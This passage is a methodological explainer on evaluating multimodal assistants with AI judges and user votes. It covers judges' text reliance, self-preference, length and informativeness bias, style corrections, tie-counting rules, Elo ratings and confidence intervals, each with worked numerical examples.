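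A judge's agreement with people may not show whether it uses the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links judges' reliance on text to a tendency to overrate informative answers. Fang and colleagues repeated their test without showing the judges the images. With the answers presented in both orders, GPT-4o's consistency with the volunteers fell only from 92.1 to 91.5 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 90.6 to 91.8 percent. On creative tasks the better-written answer often wins, so a judge can agree with people without checking the facts in the picture. A designer can run the same test and, if the image makes no difference, add pairs in which the better-written answer contradicts the image.

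Hu and colleagues' test set shows how much judges differ on harder visual questions. Three of its four parts concern generated or edited images, which multimodal assistants, as defined here, don't produce. The fourth covers reasoning about images and includes the pairs most relevant to a win rate, which consist of two text answers, one right and one wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy on all four parts | Accuracy on a right and a wrong text answer |
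|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3% | 82.5% |

People scored above 90 percent, but the gap between people and models would be smaller on ordinary pairs. For the three image-making parts, Hu and colleagues made the set harder for models by removing pairs on which nine AI judges almost all agreed, and easier for people by removing pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference.

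GPT-4o's result is a concern because GPT-4o is the judge in WildVision-Bench, ProBench, Creation-MMBench and CapArena. Hu and colleagues consider it no longer suitable for evaluating leading models. This doesn't overturn the older rankings, since most of the models in them differ widely and many of the tasks don't depend on hard visual reasoning. But when new models are compared on difficult visual tasks, the choice of judge could hide most of the difference between them. By the formula above, a judge that is right 56.5 percent of the time would turn a true win rate of 80 percent into 54 percent.

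### Changes across languages

A judge that works well in English may do worse in other languages. In one of Laskar and colleagues' examples, two answers describe a photograph of a dog tied to a bench. One is correct, and the other adds an inscription, "WATSON BOWL", that isn't there. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the correct answer in English. When the researchers translated the request and both answers into French, it picked the one with the invented inscription and praised its extra detail.

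MM-JudgeBench, a test set of more than 60,000 pairs in 25 languages, has been used to test 22 judges. On the varied requests, GPT-5's accuracy differed little between languages, ranging from 80.6 percent in Kazakh to 82.5 percent in Dutch. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open judge, averaged 68.8 percent but scored only 62.0 percent in Kazakh. The choice of judge made more difference than the language, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 40.8 percent and was below 50 percent in English too.

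These figures come from English answers that Gemini 3 Pro translated. With a weaker translator, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell to 58.1 percent, so some of the drop in Kazakh may be due to poorer translations. Translated answers also can't show whether a judge recognises natural writing by a model that answers directly in Kazakh. GPT-4o was not among the 22 judges, so the results don't show how far to trust its verdicts on ProBench's non-English tasks.

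GPT-5's accuracy varied more with the type of request than with the language. It was right on 84 percent of the pairs that tested for invented details and 88 percent of the mathematical pairs, but only 61 percent of the general requests. General requests most resemble the tasks in a typical win-rate test. People probably disagree more about them, so the low figure may partly reflect differences of taste.

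### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over equally good answers from other models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) cites several studies that examined it in models judging text. Earlier research found that AI judges overrate text they consider probable. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, suggest that this causes self-preference, because a model's own answers use wording it considers probable.

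In Creation-MMBench and ProBench, a GPT-4o judge compares every tested model with a GPT-4o reference. Because the reference answer appears in every pair, a bias towards it would lower every model's win rate. The order of the other models might hardly change, but a statement that a model beats or loses to GPT-4o could be wrong. If the judge wrongly gave GPT-4o an extra 5 percent of the tasks, a model that people prefer on 52 percent would win only 47 percent and appear to lose.

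The benchmarks' results don't show whether this happened. On ProBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly beat the reference, and the version of GPT-4o used as the judge lost to the reference on English tasks. Any bias therefore can't have been overwhelming, but Claude's true win rate might still be higher than the reported one. On Creation-MMBench, GPT-4o beat all but one of the other models, which could mean either that the judge was biased or that GPT-4o wrote better answers.

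Koyama and colleagues directly tested whether models favor their own image captions. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. All twelve then scored every caption, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores. An unbiased model may still score its own captions highly, because the captions are good or because it is a generous judge. The researchers therefore put every judge's average scores on the same scale to make generous and strict judges comparable. They then rescaled the scores for each model's captions in the same way, to see which judges rated them unusually high or low compared with the other judges.

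All twelve models rated their own captions unusually high. The effect was strongest for InternVL2.5-8B, whose rating of its own captions was 3.02 standard deviations above the average of the twelve judges' ratings. That is close to the largest possible value with twelve judges, which is a little over 3. The difference in points could still be small, though, if the other judges nearly agreed. The study is strong evidence that self-preference occurs on image tasks, but it doesn't show how much self-preference would change a win rate based on pairs of long answers.

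The problem remains when the judge is a different model from the same family as the tested model. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other LLaVA models, and Koyama and colleagues think shared components and training data may explain this. Shared mistakes are another possible cause. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a high score to its own caption, which contained an invented detail, while the other judges scored it much lower. If a judge misreads an image the same way the reference model does, it will accept the reference answer's mistake and may mark down a correct answer.

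Koyama and colleagues address this with a panel of models, weighted to make its scores match people's. The panel showed less bias towards particular models than single judges did and agreed with people about as well. Giving equal votes to judges from different developers would be simpler, but the study didn't test this. A designer who uses a single judge can at least compare its win rates with people's on the same pairs. If the judge's win rates are lower than people's only when the opposing answer comes from the judge's own model family, self-preference is a likely explanation.

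### When another judge changes the ranking

In *ProactBench* (2026), first place depended on the choice of judge. The benchmark scores text conversations against checklists, and GPT-5.4 plays the user, writes the checklists and judges the answers. GPT-5.5 came first. To check for bias towards GPT models, the researchers had two judges from other model families score the same answers from seven models in 50 conversations. Both judges ranked Qwen3.5-397B first.

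The broad order of strong, middling and weak models stayed the same, so the original ranking didn't come only from a preference for GPT models. The change at the top fits self-preference, but it could also be chance, since the two models were close and the sample was small. The new judges used the checklists that GPT-5.4 had written, so any bias in the checklists remained. Either way, the claim that GPT-5.5 is the best of the seven depends on the judge.

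Yang and colleagues made a similar check on image tasks, using three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Pixtral-Large) on the same 500 hard ProBench tasks as in their test of reference models. The three rankings had an average Spearman correlation of .979. As in the earlier test, this is reassuring about the overall order but is little evidence of how close rivals rank.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Pixtral-Large, which served as judges here, were almost tied at the top of the main ranking, and either could have ranked itself first with hardly any effect on the correlation. To show whether the choice of judge decides the winner, a designer has to publish the leading models' win rates under each judge separately. A second judge only needs to evaluate the models whose win rates are close to each other or to 50 percent.

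## How length, detail and formatting affect the result

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a houseplant with yellow leaves and asks what is wrong with it. One assistant replies that the plant has probably had too much water and needs to dry out. Another gives the same diagnosis under a bold heading, then adds other possible causes, a watering schedule and advice on drainage. Many judges would choose the second answer. If the user is a beginner, the extra advice may well be useful, and the longer answer should win. But a judge may also choose it because it looks thorough, without checking whether the advice suits the plant in the picture, and the verdict would be the same.

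### Style in users' votes

Chou and colleagues measured how style affected the votes in VisionArena's 30,000 battles, after accounting for the strength of the two models. Length had the largest effect overall, with a coefficient of .27, where 0 means no effect. This means that when two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival's wins about 57 percent of the time. For captioning, the figure is about 61 percent. They also counted named entities, such as people and places, as a rough measure of how specific an answer was.

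| Type of request | Length | Named entities |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | .27 | .13 |
| Captioning | .46 | .09 |
| Creative writing | .36 | .12 |
| Humour | .30 | .12 |
| Reading text in the image | .25 | .14 |
| Diagrams | .20 | .15 |
| Coding | .20 | .12 |
| Homework | .19 | .08 |
| Recognising entities | .17 | .25 |

Headings and lists hardly mattered, and bold text had a coefficient of only .05 overall. Length mattered most for requests that models rarely failed. Users called both answers bad in 11 percent of captioning battles but 31 percent of homework battles. Chou and colleagues suggest that most models can describe a picture's main contents correctly, so users choose between captions by style. When one answer to a homework problem is wrong, users have a better reason to choose the other.

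Style largely explains why InternVL2-26B ranked seventh of 17 on captioning. When Chou and colleagues corrected for style, it fell, as did Reka Flash, while Claude 3 Haiku, which writes shorter answers, rose on most types of request. On the 500 tasks of VisionArena-Bench, InternVL2-26B's answers averaged 515 tokens, compared with 316 for GPT-4o and 201 for Claude 3 Opus. Chou and colleagues suggest that some developers may train their models to write long, neatly formatted answers because these win votes.

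Votes on text answers show a similar preference. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had AI agents train ten language models from the same starting point and asked people to compare the models' answers. The longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that named a winner. Its share was 57 percent when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81 percent when more than 6.7 times as long.

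Long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, which makes it harder to tell which feature people like. In the first round of voting, Huang and colleagues found larger coefficients for list items (.29) and bold text (.22) than for length (.17). In the second, the coefficient for length rose to .39 and bold text had no effect. A single coefficient is therefore weak evidence about any one feature, especially here, where each round's coefficients come from fewer than 1,100 votes.

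### Correcting for style

Chou and colleagues used a correction from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran Chatbot Arena. It extends the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength and predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths. The extended version also includes the differences in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

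Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of models A and B. Each z is the difference between their answers in one feature, such as length, and each γ is the coefficient for that feature. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the total into a probability, so a total of zero gives 50 percent. The correction takes five steps:

1. Count the tokens, headings, list items and bold passages in each answer.
2. For each feature, divide the difference between the two counts by their sum. This makes answers of 500 and 520 tokens nearly equal (.02) and answers of 20 and 40 tokens very different (.33), although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.
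3. Rescale the differences so that each feature has a standard deviation of 1, which makes the coefficients comparable.
4. Fit all the strengths and coefficients together, so that the predictions match the verdicts as closely as possible.
5. Set every z to zero and calculate the win rates from the strengths alone.

Suppose a tested model faces the reference model on 500 tasks, and length is the only feature. On 400 tasks, the tested model writes 600 tokens and the reference model 200, so the difference in length divided by the combined length is +0.5. The tested model wins 280 of these, or 70 percent. On the other 100 tasks, the lengths are reversed, the value is −0.5, and the tested model wins 40 percent. Its ordinary win rate is 320 out of 500, or 64 percent.

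If the reference model's strength is set at zero and step 3 is skipped for simplicity, the tested model's strength β and the length coefficient γ must satisfy two equations:

β + 0.5γ = ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847

β − 0.5γ = ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.405

The solution is β = 0.221 and γ = 1.25. When both responses are the same length, the predicted win rate is σ(0.221), or 55.5 percent. The tested model still beats the reference model, but most of its lead came from tasks where it wrote more.

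The 55.5 percent is an estimate, since none of the 500 pairs had answers of equal length. It also assumes that the model's longer answers won more often because of their length. If its answers about cooking were longer because they contained more correct information, the regression would wrongly attribute some of the effect of that information to length.

The correction can change a ranking considerably. In LMSYS's text ranking, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports larger changes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare text answers. In July 2026, switching on the site's correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

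### The case against correcting

A corrected win rate estimates which answer would be better if both had the same length and layout, but users only see the answers as they were written. Someone who receives a two-line answer about a sick plant gets no benefit from the longer one that the model might have written. If the missing advice mattered, the short answer was worse, and the correction raises the model's score as if it had given that advice.

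In VisionArena, named entities had their largest coefficient, .25, on requests to recognise things in the image. When a user asks which building is in a photograph, the answer is its name, so a correction that held the number of names equal would remove credit for some of the ability that the task tests.

Some evidence also suggests that length often brings useful content. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,000 French votes and found that being one standard deviation longer went with 45 percent higher odds of winning among short answers, compared with 6 percent among long ones. This fits the idea that the first extra sentences supply something the user needs and later ones mostly add padding.

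One of Huang and colleagues' models is a more extreme case. Its answers had a median length of only 61 tokens, and it came last even after the correction. The agent that trained it then trained it further after receiving users' votes, which raised the median to 508 tokens. Its corrected rating went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's own version of the model to 35 behind. Either the new answers were better as well as longer, or the correction had failed to remove the effect of length.

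Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether corrected rankings agree better with accuracy benchmarks. Across 38 models, the uncorrected ranking had a Spearman correlation of .717 with a broad index of such benchmarks. Correcting for formatting gave .703, a difference that could easily be chance, and correcting for length and language as well gave .635. These results don't support the idea that a corrected ranking is closer to the models' true ability, but they don't prove the correction wrong, because user votes need not match accuracy.

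The list of features to correct for has no natural end either. Chatbot Arena (now Arena) later added emoji and tone to its correction. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and Grok-3 fell in the new ranking while Claude 3.7 rose. A cheerful tone may be empty flattery in an answer to a tax question but suit a birthday message. Adding a feature to the correction means deciding that it isn't part of quality, and the votes can't show whether that decision is right. An experiment in which people see the same content in different lengths and layouts could help. Until someone runs one, Zilinskas and colleagues' advice to publish both rankings seems sensible.

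### When the judge is an AI model

The case for correcting for length is stronger when an AI model judges the answers, because it may favor long answers more than people do. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied such a judge in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the text-only precursor of LMSYS's correction. They had a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions either concisely or in as much detail as possible, then compared these answers with the model's standard ones. The win rate was 22.9 percent for the concise answers and 64.3 percent for the detailed ones. When they used a regression to predict the verdicts for answers of equal length, the win rates ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

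The correction also raised the test's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from .94 to .98. Chatbot Arena's rankings use user votes with no such correction, so the improvement suggests that the judge liked long answers more than people did. With only 38 models in the comparison, though, the gain could be due to chance (p = .07).

For image tasks, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* attributes much of the problem to detail. The paper defines informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply, such as by adding facts, context or explanations. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show it. The other gives a name and claims that it is written on a bench. The AI judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model said the name could not be determined when asked the question directly.

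To measure this informativeness bias, the researchers took two sets of answer pairs with human preferences and used GPT-4o to label the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone. Its labels matched people's judgments on 91 and 94 percent of the pairs they checked. The researchers then calculated each judge's accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, and subtracted its accuracy on the pairs where they preferred the less informative one. A judge without this bias would score about zero. The results below are for the larger set, MLLM-as-a-Judge, where people preferred the less informative answer in 32 percent of pairs.

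| Judge | Accuracy when people prefer the more informative answer | Accuracy when they prefer the less informative one | Bias | Bias with BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 31.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 27.5 |

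GPT-4o chose the more informative answer 85 percent of the time when people preferred it and 74 percent of the time when they didn't. Its accuracy on the second group was therefore 26 percent, while guessing would give 50. Those pairs may be harder, because the judge has to find an error in the more informative answer, but difficulty alone can't explain accuracy below chance.

Two features of the study may have increased the measured bias. GPT-4o also decided which answers were more informative, so its own figure could be somewhat high. The researchers also corrected human preferences they considered wrong. In one case, annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags to one that said there were too many to count, although the picture clearly showed more than 27. People sometimes reward false precision too, so treating the corrected preferences as unbiased makes model judges look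 less like people than they are.

Length accounts for only part of the bias. The researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordy phrasing, then kept only the pairs whose lengths were within five words of each other. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. The padding may have kept the bias high by making the shorter answers less pleasant to read, but a large part of the bias probably concerns content.

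The effect on a win rate could be large. Suppose a tested model always gives the more informative answer, and people prefer its answer on half of the tasks. A judge with GPT-4o's accuracies from the table would give the model a win rate of about 80 percent.

The proposed remedy, BIRCH, makes the judge check the details before choosing between two answers. The judge first corrects each answer against the image. For example, if an answer calls an aeroplane a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show which model it is, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner". The judge then merges the two corrected answers and compares each original with the merged version. Because the merged version keeps all the supported details, the judge has less reason to penalise an answer for including them.

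BIRCH raised the accuracy of eight judges by 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and GPT-4o's from 66.5 to 75.8 percent. A simpler method, in which the judge wrote its own answer and compared the responses with it, reduced GPT-4o's bias but lowered its accuracy to 65.1 percent, because the judge rejected correct details that its own answer lacked. Prompts like WildVision-Bench's, which also have the judge answer first, may have the same problem.

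Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right on only 45 percent of the pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer. In the example above, GPT-4o with BIRCH would still give the tested model a win rate of about 72 percent instead of 50. The judge can also copy an error into the merged answer, as GPT-4o did when it included a figure of 5.2 million likes, although the chart showed 5,200 million. The extra step roughly doubled judging time in the researchers' test, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds per pair.

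### Comparing the remedies

Instructions to the judge are easy to add but seem to have little effect. BIRCH's final prompt instructs the judge to ignore length, yet GPT-4o was still 20 points more accurate when the better answer was the longer one. ProBench's judge had to weigh both conciseness and completeness. When Yang and colleagues sorted each model's losses by reason, conciseness accounted for only 8 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's losses and completeness for 53 percent. Even for the much wordier Pixtral-Large, conciseness accounted for just 9 percent.

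A length limit constrains the answers themselves. If every model, including the reference model, has to answer in at most 150 words, none can win by writing 600. This suits a product with little screen space. For other products, it tests a behaviour that users won't see, and it penalises models that are bad at keeping to a limit. It also leaves most of the informativeness bias in place, as the padded answers suggest, because confidently inventing a name takes no more words than admitting that the name isn't visible.

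The regression needs no new answers or verdicts, so a designer can apply it to saved results and publish the win rate with and without the correction. Yang and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o's verdicts in ProBench. The main risks are that it removes real merit and that developers can exploit it. Dubois and colleagues kept only those GPT-4 answers that were good and about as long as the reference answers, and cut the rest, which were most of them, to a few characters. The regression attributed the losses to length, giving a corrected win rate of 25.9 percent when the actual rate was 3.7 percent. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length lowered the corrected rate, but only to 12.2 percent.

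A less drastic correction would remove only the part of the judge's preference for length that people don't share. The designer would fit one length coefficient to the judge's verdicts and another to human verdicts on the same pairs, then use the human coefficient to calculate the win rate. None of these studies tested this, and it would require many human verdicts. With 300 pairs, the margin of error on the human coefficient would be about .23, nearly as large as the .27 that Chou and colleagues found.

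Scoring facts separately, as Creation-MMBench does, handles false detail best. It would penalise the long answer about the houseplant for any drainage advice that doesn't fit the pot in the photograph, but not for its length. It doesn't measure how much correct detail a user wants, and it still depends on a judge that interprets the image well. It therefore works best alongside the win rate. A model that wins often but scores poorly on facts is probably winning because of its presentation.

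## Turning verdicts into a win rate

Once the judge has compared every pair of answers, the designer reduces hundreds of verdicts to one or two numbers. How the designer counts ties, strong verdicts and failed answers can shift a score by several points or reverse the order of two models.

### Win rate and reward

For every model on WildVision-Bench, Lu and colleagues published the number of verdicts of each kind, so anyone can recalculate the scores. The win rate counts the tasks on which the judge found the tested model's answer much better or better than Claude-3-Sonnet's. For GPT-4o, that gives:

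win rate = (much better + better) / all tasks = (255 + 148) / 500 = 80.6%

The reward also takes into account how clear each win or loss was. A verdict of "much better" is worth 1 point, "better" ½, a tie 0, "worse" −½ and "much worse" −1:

reward = 100 × (much better + ½ × better − ½ × worse − much worse) / all tasks

GPT-4o's answers were worse on 72 tasks and much worse on 11, so its reward is 100 × (255 + 74 − 36 − 11) / 500 = 56.4. The scale runs from −100 to +100, and a model scores zero when its wins and losses balance. Creation-MMBench (Fang et al.) uses the same measure.

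The table shows results for some of the WildVision models. The last column is a third published score, which comes from a fitted rating.

| Model | Much better / better / tie / worse / much worse | Win rate | Win rate, ties as half | Reward | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 255 / 148 / 14 / 72 / 11 | 80.6% | 82.0% | +56.4 | 89.41 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 103 / 162 / 48 / 141 / 46 | 53.0% | 57.8% | +13.5 | 62.15 |
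| Yi-VL-Plus | 98 / 166 / 29 / 124 / 83 | 52.8% | 55.7% | +7.2 | 55.09 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-34B | 90 / 156 / 26 / 145 / 83 | 49.2% | 51.8% | +2.5 | 51.91 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 59 / 119 / 17 / 161 / 144 | 35.6% | 37.3% | −21.2 | 33.48 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54 / 99 / 47 / 228 / 72 | 30.6% | 35.3% | −16.5 | 37.70 |
| CogVLM | 75 / 78 / 15 / 172 / 160 | 30.6% | 32.1% | −26.4 | 31.88 |

Claude 3 Haiku and CogVLM have the same win rate because both won 153 tasks. But CogVLM's answer was much worse than the reference answer on 160 tasks and Haiku's on only 72, so Haiku's reward is about 10 points higher. DeepSeek-VL-7B won 25 more tasks than Haiku but has a lower reward. Someone choosing between DeepSeek-VL-7B and Haiku has to decide whether frequent wins matter more than avoiding bad losses.

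The reward assumes that a much better answer is worth exactly twice as much as a better one, but nothing in the judge's instructions establishes that ratio. A judge that uses the extreme verdicts freely will also produce larger rewards than a cautious one. The win rate is easier to interpret, so it makes sense to publish it alongside the reward and the counts.

### How to count ties

LLaVA-NEXT-34B won 246 tasks, lost 228 and tied 26. Its published win rate is 49.2 percent, which looks like a narrow defeat, although it won more tasks than it lost. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 51.8 percent:

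win rate with ties as half = (wins + ½ × ties) / all tasks = (246 + 13) / 500 = 51.8%

When ties count as tasks not won, a model equal to the reference has a win rate below 50 percent if there are any ties. The project's dataset page, *WildVision-Bench*, lists the reference model itself, Claude-3-Sonnet, with 499 ties and one "better", for a win rate of 0.2 percent. In general, if a share t of the tasks are ties, a model equal to the reference wins (1 − t)/2 of all tasks. With LLaVA-NEXT-34B's share of ties, that is 47.4 percent.

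A designer can also leave ties out and divide the wins by the wins plus the losses. The three rules give similar results when ties are rare, but not when they are common, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Creation-MMBench, where more than half of the verdicts were ties:

| Rule | LLaVA-NEXT-34B on WildVision-Bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Creation-MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ties count as not won | 49.2% | 12.5% |
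| Ties count as half a win | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| Ties left out | 51.9% | 27.9% |

All three win rates for Claude are correct, but they treat ties differently. The judge preferred Claude's answer in 12.5 percent of all comparisons and in 27.9 percent of those that weren't ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 40.1 percent.

Counting a tie as half a win is the best default for a headline figure. A model equal to the reference then scores 50 percent, and the two models' win rates always add up to 100. But a model that scores 40 percent with mostly ties is different from one that scores 40 percent with clear wins and losses, so the share of ties belongs next to the win rate.

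The rule for counting ties also affects the gap between tested models. Claude 3 Opus won only one more task than Yi-VL-Plus, so it leads by 0.2 percentage points when ties count as nothing. Opus also tied 19 more tasks and lost 20 fewer, so its lead grows to 2.1 points when ties count as half a win.

### When the two orders disagree

If the judge sees each pair in both orders, every task has two verdicts. The designer first restates both from the tested model's side, because "the first answer is better" favours the tested model in one order and the reference model in the other. The designer can then average them, as Fang and colleagues do. On their scale from −2 to +2, "better" (+1) in one order and "worse" (−1) in the other average to zero, while "much better" (+2) and "worse" (−1) average to +0.5.

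A win rate can be calculated by scoring each win as 1, each tie as ½ and each loss as 0, then averaging the scores. Suppose the judge prefers the tested model in both orders on 40 of 100 tasks and the reference model in both orders on 30. On the other 30, it picks whichever answer comes first. Those 30 tasks count as ties, so the win rate is (40 + 15) / 100, or 55 percent.

If the designer instead counts a win only when the assistant wins in both orders, the win rate falls to 40 percent. Dropping the 30 conflicting tasks gives 40 wins out of 70, or 57 percent. As with ties, averaging keeps 50 percent as the point of equality and uses every task. The share of conflicts is also worth reporting.

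Averaging the two verdicts can add to the tested model's reward even when the judge contradicts itself, as when a "much better" turns into a "worse" after the answers change places. A stricter design can score every task with conflicting winners as a tie.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale

A win rate is enough when every model faces the same reference model on the same tasks. On a user-vote leaderboard, the models face different opponents, and a model that mostly meets weak ones will have a flattering win rate. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by fitting all the models' strengths together. On the Elo scale, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is:

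P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the difference between the two ratings, R_A and R_B, matters, so the designer can set the zero point anywhere. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 percent of the time, 200 points to 76 percent, and 400 points to 91 percent, or odds of ten to one.

Suppose model X wins 60 percent of its contests against an opponent rated 1000, and model Y wins 50 percent against one rated 1100. X's rating is 1000 + 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 1070, and Y's is 1100, so Y is the stronger model despite its lower win rate.

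If Elo ratings are updated after every contest, they depend on the order of the contests. Suppose two models, A and B, both start at 1000, and a rating can change by at most 32 points per contest. If A wins the first contest and loses the second, it ends at 998.5. If it loses first and then wins, it ends at 1001.5. Lu and colleagues avoided this by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. They counted every vote twice so that a tie could count as one win for each side.

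The rating model assumes that a single number describes how well an assistant does against every opponent, which is only roughly true. In the user votes collected by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o's rating of 1235 and GPT-4V's of 1132 imply that GPT-4o would win 64 percent of their contests, but it won 77 percent. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since GPT-4o had only 434 contests against all opponents combined, or to a different treatment of ties.

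With a single reference model, the rating contains no more information than the win rate it corresponds to. In ProBench, Yang and colleagues fixed the reference version of GPT-4o at 1114 and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a win rate of 65.84 percent. The rating follows directly:

R = 1114 + 400 × log₁₀(0.6584 / 0.3416) ≈ 1228

This is exactly the published rating. The same formula turns the weakest model's win rate of 3.54 percent into its published rating of 540. Both numbers include the correction for style. The probability formula printed in the paper swaps the two ratings, which would give the stronger model the lower chance of winning, but the published figures follow the correct version.

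The Elo scale changes how large the gaps look. Ten Elo points are worth about 1.4 percentage points of win rate near 50 percent, but only 0.2 near 3.5 percent. Ratings can also be used to predict results between models that the judge never compared directly. Claude's 110-point lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro implies that it would win 65 percent of direct contests, but the judge compared each of them only with GPT-4o. The prediction holds only if the judge's preferences are consistent across opponents.

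### WildVision's third score

The fitted score in the WildVision table is also a win rate converted from a rating. GPT-4o's 89.41 is much higher than its plain win rate of 80.6 percent because strong verdicts carry extra weight in the fit. The published counts are enough to work out the weights. If each strong verdict counts as three ordinary ones and each tie as half a win, GPT-4o's score is:

(3 × 255 + 148 + ½ × 14) / (3 × 255 + 148 + 14 + 72 + 3 × 11) = 920 / 1,032 = 89.15%

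The dataset page lists GPT-4o's score as 89.15. Excluding the reference model, the same rule reproduces 19 of the 20 scores there to two decimal places. The exception is a small LLaVA model, which is listed at 15.5, while the rule gives 16.2. The scores in the paper differ from those on the dataset page by up to 0.3 points, perhaps because the researchers ran the fit again.

GPT-4o therefore has a win rate of 80.6, 82.0 or 89 percent from the same 500 verdicts. The last figure is much higher because 255 of GPT-4o's wins were strong, compared with only 11 of its losses. It is a reasonable way to reward clear wins, but it would mislead a reader who took it as the share of tasks on which GPT-4o gave the better answer.

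### How uncertain a win rate is

A different sample of 500 similar tasks would give a somewhat different win rate. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For n tasks and a win rate p without ties, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a 50 percent win rate on 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that far, or 4.4 points, in each direction. LLaVA-NEXT-34B's 49.2 percent therefore has an interval from about 45 to 54 percent, so the test can't show whether it is better or worse than Claude-3-Sonnet under any of the tie rules. GPT-4o's 80.6 percent has an interval from about 77 to 84 percent. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many tasks.

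For rewards, ratings and weighted scores, it is easier to estimate the uncertainty by resampling:

1. Draw 500 tasks at random from the 500 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the score from the verdicts on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores.

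The designer has to resample whole tasks, with all their verdicts. Judging each pair in both orders produces 1,000 verdicts on 500 tasks, but the two verdicts on a task usually agree, so they carry less information than verdicts on 1,000 separate tasks would. The same applies to several questions about one photograph. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests models with several paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

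WildVision's published intervals seem to be too narrow because they treat the three copies of each strong verdict as extra evidence, when the copies only change its weight. For LLaVA-NEXT-34B's fitted score, Lu and colleagues give an interval from 3.1 points below to 2.4 above. Based on the published counts, resampling whole tasks would give about 5 points in each direction. Resampling the three copies as if they were separate tasks would give about 3.3, much closer to the published interval.

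*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the site's user-vote leaderboards, calculates intervals directly from a formula, which is faster than resampling. Neither method accounts for mistakes by the judge. If the judge favours the reference model, the whole interval is too low, and adding tasks only makes it narrower around the wrong value.

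### Comparing two models task by task

When two tested models answered the same tasks, comparing them task by task uses more of the information than checking whether their intervals overlap, which is what people often do. Some tasks are easy to win because the reference answer is poor, and both models tend to win those. A task-by-task comparison removes this shared variation.

Suppose model A wins 275 of 500 tasks and model B wins 250, a difference of 5 percentage points. The results break down as follows:

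| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 200 | 75 |
| A loses | 50 | 175 |

The models had the same result on 375 tasks, so only the other 125 affect the difference between their win rates, and A won 75 of them. Comparing the models task by task gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference and a 95 percent interval from about 0.6 to 9.4. If the two win rates came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error would be 3.2 points and the interval would run from about −1 to +11, so B could still be as good as A.

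The general formula for the variance of the difference on a task is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two models' results rise and fall together. Dividing this variance by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired analysis for general use because it makes a comparison more precise without new data.

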